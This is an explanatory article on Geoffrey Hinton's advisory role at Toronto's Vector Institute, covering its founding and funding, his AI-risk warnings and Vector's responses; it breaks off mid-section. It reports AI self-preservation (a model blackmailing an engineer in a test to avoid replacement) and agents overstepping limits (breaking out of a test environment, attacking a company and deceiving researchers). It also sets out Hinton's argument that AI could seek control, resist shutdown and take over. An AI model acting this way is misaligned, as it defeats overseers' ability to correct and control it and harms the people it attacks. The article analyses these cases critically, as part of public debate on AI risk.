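# Geoffrey Hinton as chief scientific advisor of the Vector Institute

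## How did the Vector Institute begin, and what was Hinton's part in it?

The Vector Institute is an independent non-profit institute for artificial intelligence (AI) research in Toronto. It opened in March 2017 with money from the Canadian government, the province of Ontario and a group of companies. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its founders, became its chief scientific advisor. In May 2023 he left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, but kept his Vector post as a volunteer. Vector's best-known founder was now warning the public about AI, while its funders were paying the institute to promote the use of AI.

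Hinton works on neural networks, computer systems loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples. Most current AI uses deep learning, which means training networks with many layers to find patterns in data. Hinton was already doing this work at the University of Toronto in the 1980s, and for a long time few others thought it promising. In 2012 he and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, incorporated DNNresearch, which they sold to Google in March 2013. The students moved to Google. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* reports that Hinton arranged to divide his time between Google and his university research, and that Google had recently given his research group $600,000. He received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 2019 and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

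### The graduates who left

By 2016 companies wanted people trained in deep learning, and Toronto was losing the ones it trained. "Virtually all PhD grads are leaving Canada", the University of Toronto wrote in *Vector Institute points to Toronto as the global hot spot for AI*, published at the founding. Its alumni and former professors were leading AI divisions at Google, Apple, OpenAI and Facebook. Jordan Jacobs, a Toronto entrepreneur and co-founder of Vector, estimated the demand at up to 5,000 people against 500 graduates a year in Canada when Henderson (2017) interviewed him for *Vector Institute aims to play key role*. Jacobs was still seeking corporate backers, so his estimate calls for some caution, but nobody seems to have disputed that demand exceeded supply.

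Before Vector, Toronto had no AI institute, although Hinton worked there. Montreal and Edmonton already had institutes, each with a famous scientist. Yoshua Bengio led Mila in Montreal, and Richard Sutton holds the same title at Amii in Edmonton that Hinton took at Vector.

### From a cottage dock to the opening

Balakrishnan (2022) gives the fullest account of the founding in *The Vector Institute at five*, for which she interviewed more than a dozen people over 15 months. Jacobs told her that Hinton and the other researchers had tried to create something similar before and that "no one cared". They tried again in 2016.

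That July Brendan Frey, a University of Toronto engineering professor who had worked with Hinton since the 1990s, pitched the idea to about 30 top executives, including bankers and insurers, on the dock of a cottage in Muskoka, north of Toronto. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau also made an appearance. Frey and his colleagues wanted an AI counterpart to the Perimeter Institute, a physics research centre in Waterloo, Ontario. Companies had so far offered far too little money, and Frey illustrated why by saying that one of his PhD students had just gone to Google for a million dollars a year, half in cash and half in stock.

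The group also began to meet every week in a windowless university building, across the hall from Hinton's office, but it lacked someone chief executives would listen to. In October 2016 Tomi Poutanen, a former student of Hinton's who had built machine learning systems in Silicon Valley, met Ed Clark at a conference. Clark, the retired head of TD Bank, was advising the Ontario premier, Kathleen Wynne. One more meeting persuaded him. Within a week Jacobs was presenting the plan to the Ontario government, and Clark was calling the heads of some of Canada's largest companies to tell them they had to sponsor it. According to Balakrishnan, the offer was that companies and governments would pool their money to attract researchers, who would do some work for Canadian firms, and no single firm would have to match Google's salaries.

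Vector opened on 30 March 2017 in the MaRS Discovery District, a cluster of research and start-up offices in downtown Toronto. The ten people in the founders' photograph from the launch are Hinton, Frey, Jacobs, Poutanen, Clark and the computer scientists Richard Zemel, Raquel Urtasun, Sanja Fidler, David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse.

Hinton was a co-founder of the Vector Institute rather than its sole founder. According to Balakrishnan, Frey made the early pitch, Jacobs and Poutanen did much of the persuading, and Clark raised the money. The Vector Institute singles out Poutanen on its staff page for his help in "envisioning and establishing" it. Hinton had been part of the earlier attempts, and his reputation gave Clark a much stronger case to make to funders. His former students were the talent that everyone wanted to keep, and the way he divided his time between Google and the university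 became the model for the researchers Vector hoped to hold in Toronto. He had also chosen not to move to California because, he told Balakrishnan, the graduate students in his department were too good a resource to give up.

### The money and the mandate

At the launch, Ontario committed C$50 million. More than 30 companies pledged a total of over C$80 million over ten years, according to the Vector Institute's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launched in Toronto* (2017). Eleven "platinum" sponsors, including Google, Nvidia and four large Canadian banks, pledged C$5 million each, and eleven "gold" sponsors pledged C$2.5 million each. These two groups account for nearly all of the corporate total.

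The federal money came through the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, a C$125 million programme that Ottawa announced in its 2017 budget and gave to CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, to run. The strategy supports the Vector, Mila and Amii institutes. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Vector aims to build an AI supercluster* (2017) put Vector's share at up to C$40 million. According to Davidson's *Canada's top international AI talent grows to 80* (2019), CIFAR set aside C$86.5 million of the programme's money to recruit and keep leading researchers, each of whom receives five years of funding as a "Canada CIFAR AI Chair". In 2021 the government renewed the strategy with about C$443 million over ten years, including C$60 million for the three institutes. Jacobs, one of Vector's founders, has said that Vector can lay claim to the idea for the federal strategy.

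Vector announced three goals in 2017:

- to be a world-leading centre for AI research
- to graduate more master's and PhD students in deep learning and machine learning than any other institution in the world
- to become the engine of an AI "super cluster" that drives the economy of Toronto, Ontario and Canada.

None of them concerns the risks of AI. The vision statement in the Vector Institute's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) refers to economic growth and improving the lives of Canadians, and the same wording appears in its *Annual report 2025-26*.

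Accounts of Ontario's support differ, mainly because there were two grants. The first was the C$50 million of March 2017. That autumn, the province promised another C$30 million to raise the number of AI master's graduates to 1,000 a year. The University of Toronto's *Ontario to boost number of STEM grads, with a focus on AI* reported at the time that this was part of Ontario's bid for Amazon's second headquarters. Clark led that bid while he chaired Vector's board. In the autumn of 2018, a new provincial government cut the second grant to C$10 million, and the press learned of the cut the following May.

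Some coverage of the funding cut was misleading. Global News' *Ontario government cuts $24 million in funding* correctly reported that Vector had been due C$30 million and got C$10 million, but did not mention the earlier C$50 million grant. Times Higher Education's *Ontario ends funding for artificial intelligence institute* (2019) put the loss at C$20 million a year. That cannot be right, since Vector recorded only C$9.2 million in Ontario grants for the whole year to March 2019. BetaKit's *Vector Institute knew about provincial AI funding cuts in the fall* fits the other figures. It describes a single cut of C$20 million, to the master's programme alone, before any student had won a scholarship under it. The earlier grant was untouched, so the two grants add up to C$60 million, the total that Ontario's economic development ministry gave Balakrishnan in 2022. The province added up to C$27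 million in 2023.

The table shows how the balance between Vector's funders has changed. It draws on the audited statements the Vector Institute (2023) posted for its first two financial years, Balakrishnan's figures for 2022, and the Vector Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2026).

| Year to 31 March | Ontario (C$ million) | Federal (C$ million) | Companies (C$ million) | Total revenue (C$ million) |
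|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 14.9 |
| 2019 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 12.5 | 29.5 |
| 2022 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 33.6 |
| 2025 | 8.1 | 14.1 | 9.1 | 36.9 |

Companies supplied about half of Vector's revenue in the first year and about a quarter in 2025, when the two governments together supplied 60%. The revenue totals include smaller items such as investment income.

### What the advisor's post is

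No public document appears to define the duties of Vector's chief scientific advisor. Vector's profile page, *Geoffrey Hinton*, covers his title and honours, then his research. Vector has used "advisor" since the day it opened, though Balakrishnan at one point calls him the "chief scientific officer", which would suggest an executive job.

The other senior posts are easier to describe. A president and chief executive runs the institute. The first, Garth Gibson, a computer scientist from Carnegie Mellon University, took office in January 2018. Tony Gaffney followed in 2023 and Glenda Crisp in 2025. Zemel was the first research director, Daniel Roy held the post more recently, and Pascal Poupart has been interim director since January 2026. An undated Vector Institute advertisement, *Scientific Director*, seems to describe the same job under a slightly different title. In it, the director reports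 to the chief executive, recruits researchers, leads the yearly review of faculty performance, deals with grievances and disputes over resources, and advises the chief executive and the board on research strategy.

A volunteer board sits above them, and Clark has chaired it from the start. Its twelve original members included Jacobs but not Hinton. The 2025-26 annual report does not list Hinton as a board member, executive or faculty member either.

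In October 2017, Vector announced that it had hired ten new faculty members, and the announcement suggests how Zemel and Hinton divided the work. Zemel said that building the team had been his top priority as research director, while Hinton welcomed the recruits (Vector Institute, 2017). Hinton had worked with some of them, and two, Jimmy Ba and Sageev Oore, had earned degrees under his supervision. An advisor with that standing can matter a great deal to recruitment and to how outsiders see an institute. But nothing on the public record shows that Hinton has a vote on Vector's budget, hiring or public positions, so neither's statements can be assumed to represent the other's views.

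### What Hinton hoped for

Hinton's statement at the launch was entirely optimistic. He called the opportunities for discovery "very exciting" and said "the applications are endless". He expected neural networks to improve health care, strengthen the economy and open new fields of science, and he was pleased that the work could happen in Canada.

In November 2022, five years later and six months before he left Google, Hinton gave Balakrishnan three measures of Vector's success. The first two were enough space and equipment to make graduate students highly productive, and money for more faculty positions in deep learning. He thought Vector had achieved both. The third was help for industry in Toronto, including start-ups and large companies that wanted to apply deep learning. He was a little more reserved about this one, saying Vector had "been helpful with that, too".

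Decent evidence supports the first two. In 2017, Vector expected to grow to about 400 researchers, students and staff within a few years. By March 2026 it counted 1,488 researchers in its community, including 57 faculty members, though many of them work mainly at universities. It also reports that 91% of employed graduates from the AI programmes it recognises have stayed in Ontario, but that figure covers master's graduates, and the founders' complaint in 2017 was about PhDs.

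Clark was blunter than Hinton about industry. Asked whether Canadian companies had become better at AI because of Vector, he told Balakrishnan, "We're not there yet."

### Who benefits

Jim Hinton, an intellectual property lawyer unrelated to Geoffrey Hinton, was harsher in the same article. He had analysed the intellectual property filings of Vector's researchers since 2017 and found a "non-existent impact on commercialization". In his view, Canadian taxpayers were funding a "skunkworks", an experimental workshop, for foreign companies such as Uber, Google, Nvidia, Amazon, Huawei and Samsung, which already had the strongest patents and data. He wanted the money to go to young Canadian companies that could not grow without it.

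After the article came out, Vector replied that sponsors get no rights to intellectual property created at Vector, that it had never had sponsorship agreements with many of the companies on Jim Hinton's list, and that its agreement with Uber had ended when Uber closed its Canadian research operation. It had already told Balakrishnan that "any IP created at Vector is Vector's".

The reply settles who owns inventions made at Vector, but not who owns those its scientists made while working for foreign companies. Several of Vector's leading scientists held such jobs. Urtasun ran a laboratory for Uber, Fidler has led one for Nvidia since 2018, and Geoffrey Hinton was at Google. The founders deliberately encouraged foreign companies to open laboratories in Toronto so that researchers could stay, and accepted that some of the benefit would go abroad. Whether this was worthwhile depends on whether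 one counts people or patents. If one counts people, Vector's supporters can point to Canadian start-ups with close ties to the institute, such as Frey's Deep Genomics, which raised US$180 million. Jim Hinton has a fair point about patents, although Vector notes that AI methods are hard to patent because they rest on mathematical formulas, which the law does not protect.

Geoffrey Hinton had his own business interests connected to Vector. When it opened, he was a vice-president at Google, one of the institute's largest sponsors, and managed a Google research team in Toronto. He left Google in 2023, but the company is still a platinum sponsor. Balakrishnan reports that Hinton has also invested his own money in two start-ups connected to Vector, but doesn't give the amounts. One is Waabi, a self-driving-truck company that Urtasun launched in 2021. The other is Cohere, which makes language software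 and whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, studied under Hinton. Radical Ventures, the investment firm that Jacobs and Poutanen co-founded, also backed both companies.

Cohere has since become important to the Canadian government, which announced in October 2026 that it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in the company. Cohere is also now a minor sponsor of Vector. If Hinton still holds his shares, he stands to gain when Canadian AI companies do well, so he has little obvious financial reason to exaggerate the dangers of AI. There is more reason to be careful with his praise of Vector's help to start-ups, because he had already invested in two of them when he gave it.

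## Why did Hinton leave Google, and what dangers did Hinton warn of?

On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* published an interview in which Hinton, then 75, announced that he had left Google. CNN reported that he had resigned the week before, after a decade of part-time work there. Hinton told the *Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have," he said, calling this "the normal excuse".

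Hinton objected to Cade Metz's article on the day it appeared. In a tweet reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), he wrote that Metz had implied he left in order to criticise Google. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, and that "Google has acted very responsibly". Brown notes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he was also leaving partly because of his age. His complaint was about competition, and The Decoder (2023) reported his view that Google had behaved as well as a company can under capitalism but still answered to its shareholders.

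### A changed forecast

Hinton's earlier worries about AI were mainly about weapons. In a 2021 address at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, he called lethal autonomous weapons "much more immediate and much more terrifying" than robots taking over, which he thought was "a very long way off". Two years later he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but had "obviously" changed his mind. CNN quotes both remarks.

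Hinton had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but he was struck by how much knowledge the new ones held for their size. The biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, against roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, according to Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*. Yet Hinton reckoned that they held about a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. He concluded that they might have a better way of learning than the brain has. As far as the interviews show, no accident or secret project at Google prompted this change of view.

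Hinton did not ask for a pause in AI development, and he did not sign the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 3 May, the day Vector issued its own statement, he told a conference that stopping might be rational but that expecting it to happen was naive. He said that companies and countries compete, and that AI is too useful in fields such as medicine.

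Hinton told the *New York Times* that companies should not scale their systems up further until they understood whether they could control them, and he thought they should put about as much effort into safety research as into capability. Taken literally, his condition on scaling was stricter than the six-month pause the letter called for, since nobody knew when anyone would meet it. But he proposed no way of making companies comply, and he told the conference that he wished he had "a nice, simple solution" to promote.

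In a lecture that October, Hinton advised students to "work on AI safety." Sorensen, who covered the lecture for the University of Toronto, writes that Hinton named three researchers already doing so: Ilya Sutskever, his partner in DNNresearch, and Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, two of Vector's founding scientists.

### The argument for loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals people did not intend and can no longer stop. Hinton's argument that this could happen has four steps:

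1. Identical copies of a digital system can pool what each of them learns, so together they can learn far more than any person.
2. A system with a goal will form sub-goals, which are intermediate steps towards it.
3. Gaining control and avoiding shutdown are useful steps towards almost any goal.
4. A system much more capable than people could outwit anyone who tried to stop it.

The point about copies comes from Hinton's technical work. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, compares digital computers with analog hardware, which has quirks that vary from one machine to the next, as they do between brains. What an analog machine learns works only on that machine and is lost when it dies, so he calls this kind of computation "mortal".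 The machine can pass on its knowledge only by having a younger machine imitate its outputs, which is slow. Digital weights run equally well on many machines, so thousands of identical copies can each learn from different data, then average the changes to their weights so that every copy has what all of them learned.

Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, according to *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, a set of notes on one of his lectures. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) He says an exchange between copies of a model with a trillion connections each involves "of the order of a trillion bits", as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. One such exchange carries as many bits as ten billion sentences, which would take nearly 1,600 years to say at one sentence every five seconds, day and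 night.

The calculation compares how many bits can be shared, not how much knowledge they convey. Many of the bits in an update may add little new, while one short sentence can change a listener's beliefs about many things. Hinton sometimes makes a more modest claim, as in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, which describes digital copies as "millions of times more efficient than us" at sharing information. Hinton also acknowledges that digital computing uses far more energy than a brain does.

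This step is well-established engineering. Developers train large models by running copies on different hardware and combining the results, as Hinton described in his 2023 abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference. He went further at the May 2023 conference, saying, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." But chatbots' weights generally stay fixed while the public uses them, so what one copy picks up in a conversation does not automatically reach the others.

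In 2023, Hinton worried that somebody would eventually give AI systems "the ability to create their own subgoals", though he noted that some versions of ChatGPT could already do this. AI agents now do it routinely when they break a task into steps and carry them out.

The third step concerns control and shutdown. An AI system might resist shutdown simply because it couldn't finish its task once someone had turned it off. Extra money, computing power or access would also help with nearly any task. People misunderstand this step most often, but Hinton doesn't assume that the system would hate people or fear death. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts an example he gave *The Atlantic* in September 2026, in which an AI system has the task of reducing carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise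 that people wanted less carbon dioxide in order to live better, so they could not have meant for it to kill them. But even a benevolent superintelligence, Hinton said, would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

There is now some evidence for this step. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test. The company had given the model an invented office job and emails showing that the engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Such cases, which Hinton often cites, show that a model can go from pursuing a goal to protecting itself without being told to. They are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the testers had designed the situation to leave the model few other options.

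The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is stronger evidence because it happened outside an invented scenario. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked the company together. According to Ma, the agents had been told to work out how to exploit a software flaw. Hinton stresses that they learned to collaborate and deceived the researchers about what they were doing. In September OpenAI disclosed more hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. The agents overstepped their limits in pursuit of a goal, but that goal was itself to hack something, and they don't seem to have been seeking power for any purpose beyond it.

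The final step, that people could not stop such a system, is still conjecture. Hinton expects manipulation to matter more than force, because a system that had read "everything Machiavelli ever wrote" could get people to act for it. In May 2023 he said he knew of no examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. That is a reasonable ground for worry, but it generalises from animals and people, which evolved to compete with one another. No AI system has yet taken lasting control from people who were trying to stop it, and none is yet a superintelligence, meaning far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hinton says most experts now expect AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade.

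### Misuse and jobs

Hinton also warned that people could misuse AI. He told the *New York Times* that it was hard to see how to "prevent the bad actors from using it for bad things" (Fortune, 2023). He feared that many people would "not be able to know what is true anymore" and that authoritarian governments would use AI to manipulate elections. He also mentioned people who want to build robot soldiers. In Toronto in June 2025, he added that AI agents would find creative new ways to get passwords.

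Asked in September 2026 how a superintelligent system could do irreparable harm, Hinton listed engineered viruses, mass manipulation and attacks on banking, power and water systems. He said the list missed the point, because the task is to make sure that such a system never wants to do harm (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). This would not be enough to stop people from using AI to cause the same harms, since a perfectly obedient system might be safe from loss of control but still very dangerous in the hands of a terrorist.

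Hinton has also warned since 2023 that AI will take jobs, possibly on a massive scale. In 2016 he had predicted that radiologists would stop reading scans within five years. According to CEOInterviews, he has since admitted that he was wrong, because he did not fully understand what radiologists do and because demand for health care can grow.

### What the odds rest on

Hinton gave his best-known estimate in December 2024, when he told BBC radio that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within three decades. He said the odds had gone up, according to Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024). AI researchers call such an estimate "p(doom)", and there is no scientific way to calculate it, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out.

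Hinton agrees. In September 2026 he told Australian radio that people were estimating the odds by instinct, and that the honest range was well above 1% and well below 99%. He made the same point in the Nobel Prize organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, saying "We really don't know" and calling it crazy to claim either that everything will be fine or that AI will inevitably take over.

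Hinton's estimates also don't all refer to the same outcome. In July 2025 he put the chance of catastrophic harm, which need not mean extinction, at 20% within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). In October 2026, the headline of Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him as giving a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us", only weeks after he had said "well above" 1%. Perhaps he had a narrower outcome in mind, or had become more hopeful. Either way, it would be a mistake to read much into the difference between any two of these figures.

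Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, attacked the 10% to 20% estimate in September 2026 as "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes Hinton's reply in a *Guardian* interview of 13 October. He said he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that people would not get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. A few years ago, he said, others had dismissed rogue agents that talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened". He thought people had only a couple of years to adapt to the "alien beings" they were creating.

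Huang sells the chips that AI companies use, and "all" is an exaggeration, though the radiology forecast counts in his favour. He is right that the estimate has no scientific basis, as Hinton concedes. The bus comparison explains why a 10% risk would be unacceptable, but it doesn't show that the risk is anywhere near 10%. People board buses every day knowing there is a very small chance of a crash. Hinton's case for urgent action therefore depends on the risk not being tiny, and the evidence for that is the behaviour of AI systems and the lack of any proven way to control something smarter than people.

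### From no solution to several

When Hinton left Google, he had no remedy for the dangers he warned of. He thought that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. The only good exception he could find was a baby controlling its mother, and he noted that it had taken a lot of evolution to make that happen. In 2025, he drew on this example to argue that AI developers should give superintelligent systems something like maternal instincts, so that the systems would care about people even when people could no longer control them.

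He presented the idea in August at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, where he said that attempts to keep people "dominant" over AI would fail, according to Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity*. Later that year he said he had held the view for only a few months, according to TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Hinton has not supplied a method. Nobody knows how to build a reliable equivalent of maternal care into a neural network, or how to check that it would survive as the system grew more capable. Even so, he has become slightly more optimistic, both because AI might care about people and because it might be limited to answering questions without ever acting.

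Hinton has also moved towards supporting legal limits on AI. In October 2025 he signed a statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. In September 2026 he backed a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the development of AI. Hinton said it would be foolish to build systems smarter than people before someone had worked out how to control them.

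Hinton told *The Atlantic* that slowing down was better than nothing, but that governments also needed independent evaluators to test the models. After briefing US senators that month, he said Congress might have only a year left to act. He favours a system like drug approval, in which companies must show that a product is safe before they sell it. On 13 October, he and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and to record containment failures.

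These positions don't fit together perfectly, because Hinton says that regulation should be like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, but a ban on superintelligence is a brake. The best way to reconcile them is to treat superintelligence as a special case. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave on 6 October, reports him saying that AI will not stop and that people should not refuse to use it. He uses it himself, and had discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed and ran the experiment within minutes. That work would once have taken a week. By November he was less sure that the benefits had been worth it. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* quotes him in its headline as saying "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it".

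### LeCun and Frosst

Yann LeCun is probably Hinton's most prominent scientific critic. He shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and worked in Hinton's Toronto group in the 1980s. LeCun has long argued that language models learn mostly from text and so lack a proper understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that these models were not as smart as a cat. He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. In his view, engineers choose a machine's objectives and can build in guardrails such as submission to people.

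Hinton replied in July 2025 that language models were already behaving in worrying ways, including trying to blackmail engineers to avoid shutdown. He compared AI to a "cute tiger cub", which is harmless only until it grows up. Since then, hundreds of AI agents have organised an attack on a company, which weakens LeCun's point about planning, though the agents may still lack other abilities.

His point about objectives has held up better, and the two men agree on it more than they seem to. When Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts, LeCun called the idea a simplified version of what he had been suggesting for years. Both think safety depends on how people design the system's goals. LeCun thinks engineers can make AI submissive, while Hinton expects submission to fail once AI is smarter than people and would rather it cared about them. Neither has shown that his design would work in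 a superintelligent system.

Nick Frosst, a Cohere co-founder and former student of Hinton's who worked with him at Google in Toronto, debated Hinton at the University of Toronto in June 2025. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) reports that Frosst agreed AI safety was important but disputed the extent and nature of the risks. On stage, he called systems that predict the next word "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree". He mainly objects to the idea that current methods lead to human-level intelligence, and told the *New York Times* in 2025 that these systems work very differently from people and would not be enough to get there.

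Hinton replied that language models do understand what they read and write, and are "quite close" to people in consciousness. The dispute about consciousness matters little to the argument about control, since a system with no inner life could still pursue a goal and resist shutdown. That argument depends on whether systems built on prediction can become capable enough to be dangerous, and the hacks of 2026 suggest that they can, at least in computer security. Frosst has a commercial interest in playing down the risks, but Hinton invested his own money in the same company.

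## How did the Vector Institute respond to Hinton's warnings?

On 3 May 2023, two days after the *New York Times* published its interview with Hinton, the Vector Institute (2023) issued a short statement. Vector wrote that its vision and mission "do not contradict Dr. Hinton's cautions" and that his concerns "further legitimize" its work. It described both ignoring the risks of AI and pausing all AI research as "unhelpful", and said it was time for governments and institutions to enact "trust principles". It also confirmed that Hinton was staying on as chief scientific advisor "on a voluntary basis".

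Vector summed up Hinton's concern as "the misuse of generative AI systems", meaning systems that produce content such as text and images, though misuse was only one of the dangers he had warned of. The institute wrote about responsible use and development, and did not mention extinction or loss of control.

In an interview on 5 May, Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and said politicians had to be involved, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023). In a tweet the same day, quoted in Daniel's *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (2023), he said development should continue, with "comparable resources" for making AI safe.

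| Issue | Hinton, May 2023 | Vector, 3 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Misuse, and AI taking control from people | Misuse |
| A pause | Unrealistic, because rivals would carry on | Unhelpful |
| Scaling up | Wait until developers know whether they can control the systems | No position |
| Resources | As much for safety as for development | No commitment |
| Governments | Politicians must be involved | Governments should enact trust principles |

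Neither Hinton nor the Vector Institute supported a pause, but Vector was rejecting a halt to "all AI research". The best-known proposal, the March 2023 open letter, would have halted only the training of the most powerful systems.

Vector also argued that learning to deploy AI responsibly was the best way to guard against its misuse. That makes sense for a bank or a hospital worried about its own systems, but it does much less to stop criminals, who won't follow the bank's rules, and nothing to stop a laboratory elsewhere from building an AI system it can't control.

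Vector kept making the argument but stopped naming Hinton. In his letter for the Vector Institute's *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023), the chair, Ed Clark, wrote that "reasonable concerns" about powerful models "further legitimize" Vector's work, and repeated the point about responsible deployment almost word for word. Tony Gaffney, then chief executive, acknowledged in his own letter that AI's promises came with risk, but the "worrying signs" he reported were that Canada was investing less than its competitors in generative AI.

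### The trust and safety principles

On 14 June 2023 the Vector Institute (2023) published six principles for organisations that develop or use AI. This time it did name the larger danger, writing that new AI models had revealed "the short-term and existential risks of AI" to the public. In brief, the principles are:

- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- Its design should reflect democratic values.
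- It should respect people's privacy and security.
- It should remain robust, secure and safe throughout its life.
- People should get enough information to understand and challenge its results.
- Organisations should be accountable for the systems they deploy or operate.

Some of this overlaps with what Hinton had asked for. In the first principle, Vector refuses to develop lethal autonomous weapons or AI for political coercion, and in the last it accepts that legislation is necessary. But existential risk appears only in the introduction. The fourth principle comes closest to addressing it by requiring organisations to keep assessing their systems' risks. None of the six covers systems that resist shutdown or specifies when developers should stop making a system more capable.

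Hinton's warnings were probably not the main source of the principles. Vector built them on the approach of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and took the language about risk from discussions with companies and regulators in its Managing AI Risk project. That project was under way by autumn 2022, months before Hinton left Google.

Vector promised to update its code of conduct to match its AI Trust and Safety Principles. The code requires Vector's research and products to comply with the law or, where no law applies, with industry best practices "such as Vector's AI Trust and Safety Principles". The principles therefore have some force inside Vector, but other organisations can ignore them.

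### Two messages at Collision

Hinton spoke at Collision, a large technology conference in Toronto, on 28 June 2023. He told the audience that AI models might "develop the goal of taking control", and "if they do that, we're in trouble". The University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves* reports that he listed six risks: bias, unemployment, online echo chambers, fake news, "battle robots" and the existential risk to humanity. Hinton said that an editorial just published in *Nature* had dismissed talk of existential risk as fear-mongering that distracted from the actual risks. He insisted that the existential risk was real too.

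He also complained that for every 99 "very smart people" trying to make AI better, one was trying to work out how to stop it from taking over. He suggested that government could encourage the big companies to put comparable resources into that problem.

Ontario announced up to C$27 million for Vector at the same conference. The money was meant to connect more companies with Vector's engineers and researchers, "accelerate the safe and responsible adoption of ethical AI", and make small and medium-sized businesses more competitive, according to the Ontario Centre of Innovation's *Ontario Supporting More Innovation in Growing Tech Sector* (2023). Vic Fedeli, the minister responsible, said the funding would help companies grow and create "good-paying jobs". The Vector Institute (2023) mentioned talent, competitiveness and "safe adoption" in its own notice.

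Hinton wanted more people working on how to control AI, but Ontario paid for more companies to use it. The money came from a C$107 million programme already in Ontario's 2022 budget, as a headline on *Vector's media and brand centre* shows, so it was not a rebuff to Hinton. His warnings don't seem to have changed the programme's purpose. In the announcement, "safe" described the kind of AI that companies should adopt, and Ontario set nothing aside for research on loss of control.

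### The *Science* paper

Vector went much further in May 2024, when it promoted a paper in the journal *Science* called "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress". Five of its 25 authors came from Vector: Hinton, Jeff Clune, Gillian Hadfield, Sheila McIlraith and Tegan Maharaj. As summarised in the Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024), they recommended that:

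- large technology companies and public funders spend a greater share of their AI research budgets on safety
- countries reach agreements on AI governance, to deal with the competition between them
- global safety standards apply to AI systems, with legal accountability for violations
- each country create an institution with the expertise and authority to enforce standards quickly.

Vector now told readers plainly that the authors feared that humans could lose control of AI and even go extinct. Its research director, Daniel Roy, called the recommendations "an excellent starting point". Gaffney said they would be "on the table" at a forum he was about to attend in South Korea, where governments were holding an AI safety summit.

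Neither man committed Vector to anything. The recommendation on budgets mattered most to Vector because governments provide most of its income. If governments had followed it, they might have given Vector more money for safety or attached new conditions to its grants. Vector presented the paper as a showcase of Canadian expertise, which is reasonable for an institute to do with its researchers' work but doesn't amount to adopting their proposals.

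In March 2024, Hinton and Hadfield took part in a meeting of AI scientists in Beijing and contributed to its statement on preventing high-risk AI development. The Vector Institute's *AI Policy, regulation, and thought leadership* lists the meeting among examples of work on regulation and standards, and identifies Hinton by his Vector title.

### Testing eleven models

In April 2025 Vector published safety work of its own, the *State of Evaluation Study*, for which its engineers tested 11 leading models on 16 benchmarks, or standard tests. A team of five had begun the work the previous summer, according to The Logic. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

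Some tests consisted of single questions about general knowledge, reasoning or images. In others, the model had to act as an agent, taking a series of steps and using tools such as a web browser. Two agent tests concerned safety. AgentHarm measures how a model responds to harmful requests, and "capture the flag" exercises measure how well it can hack into a practice system.

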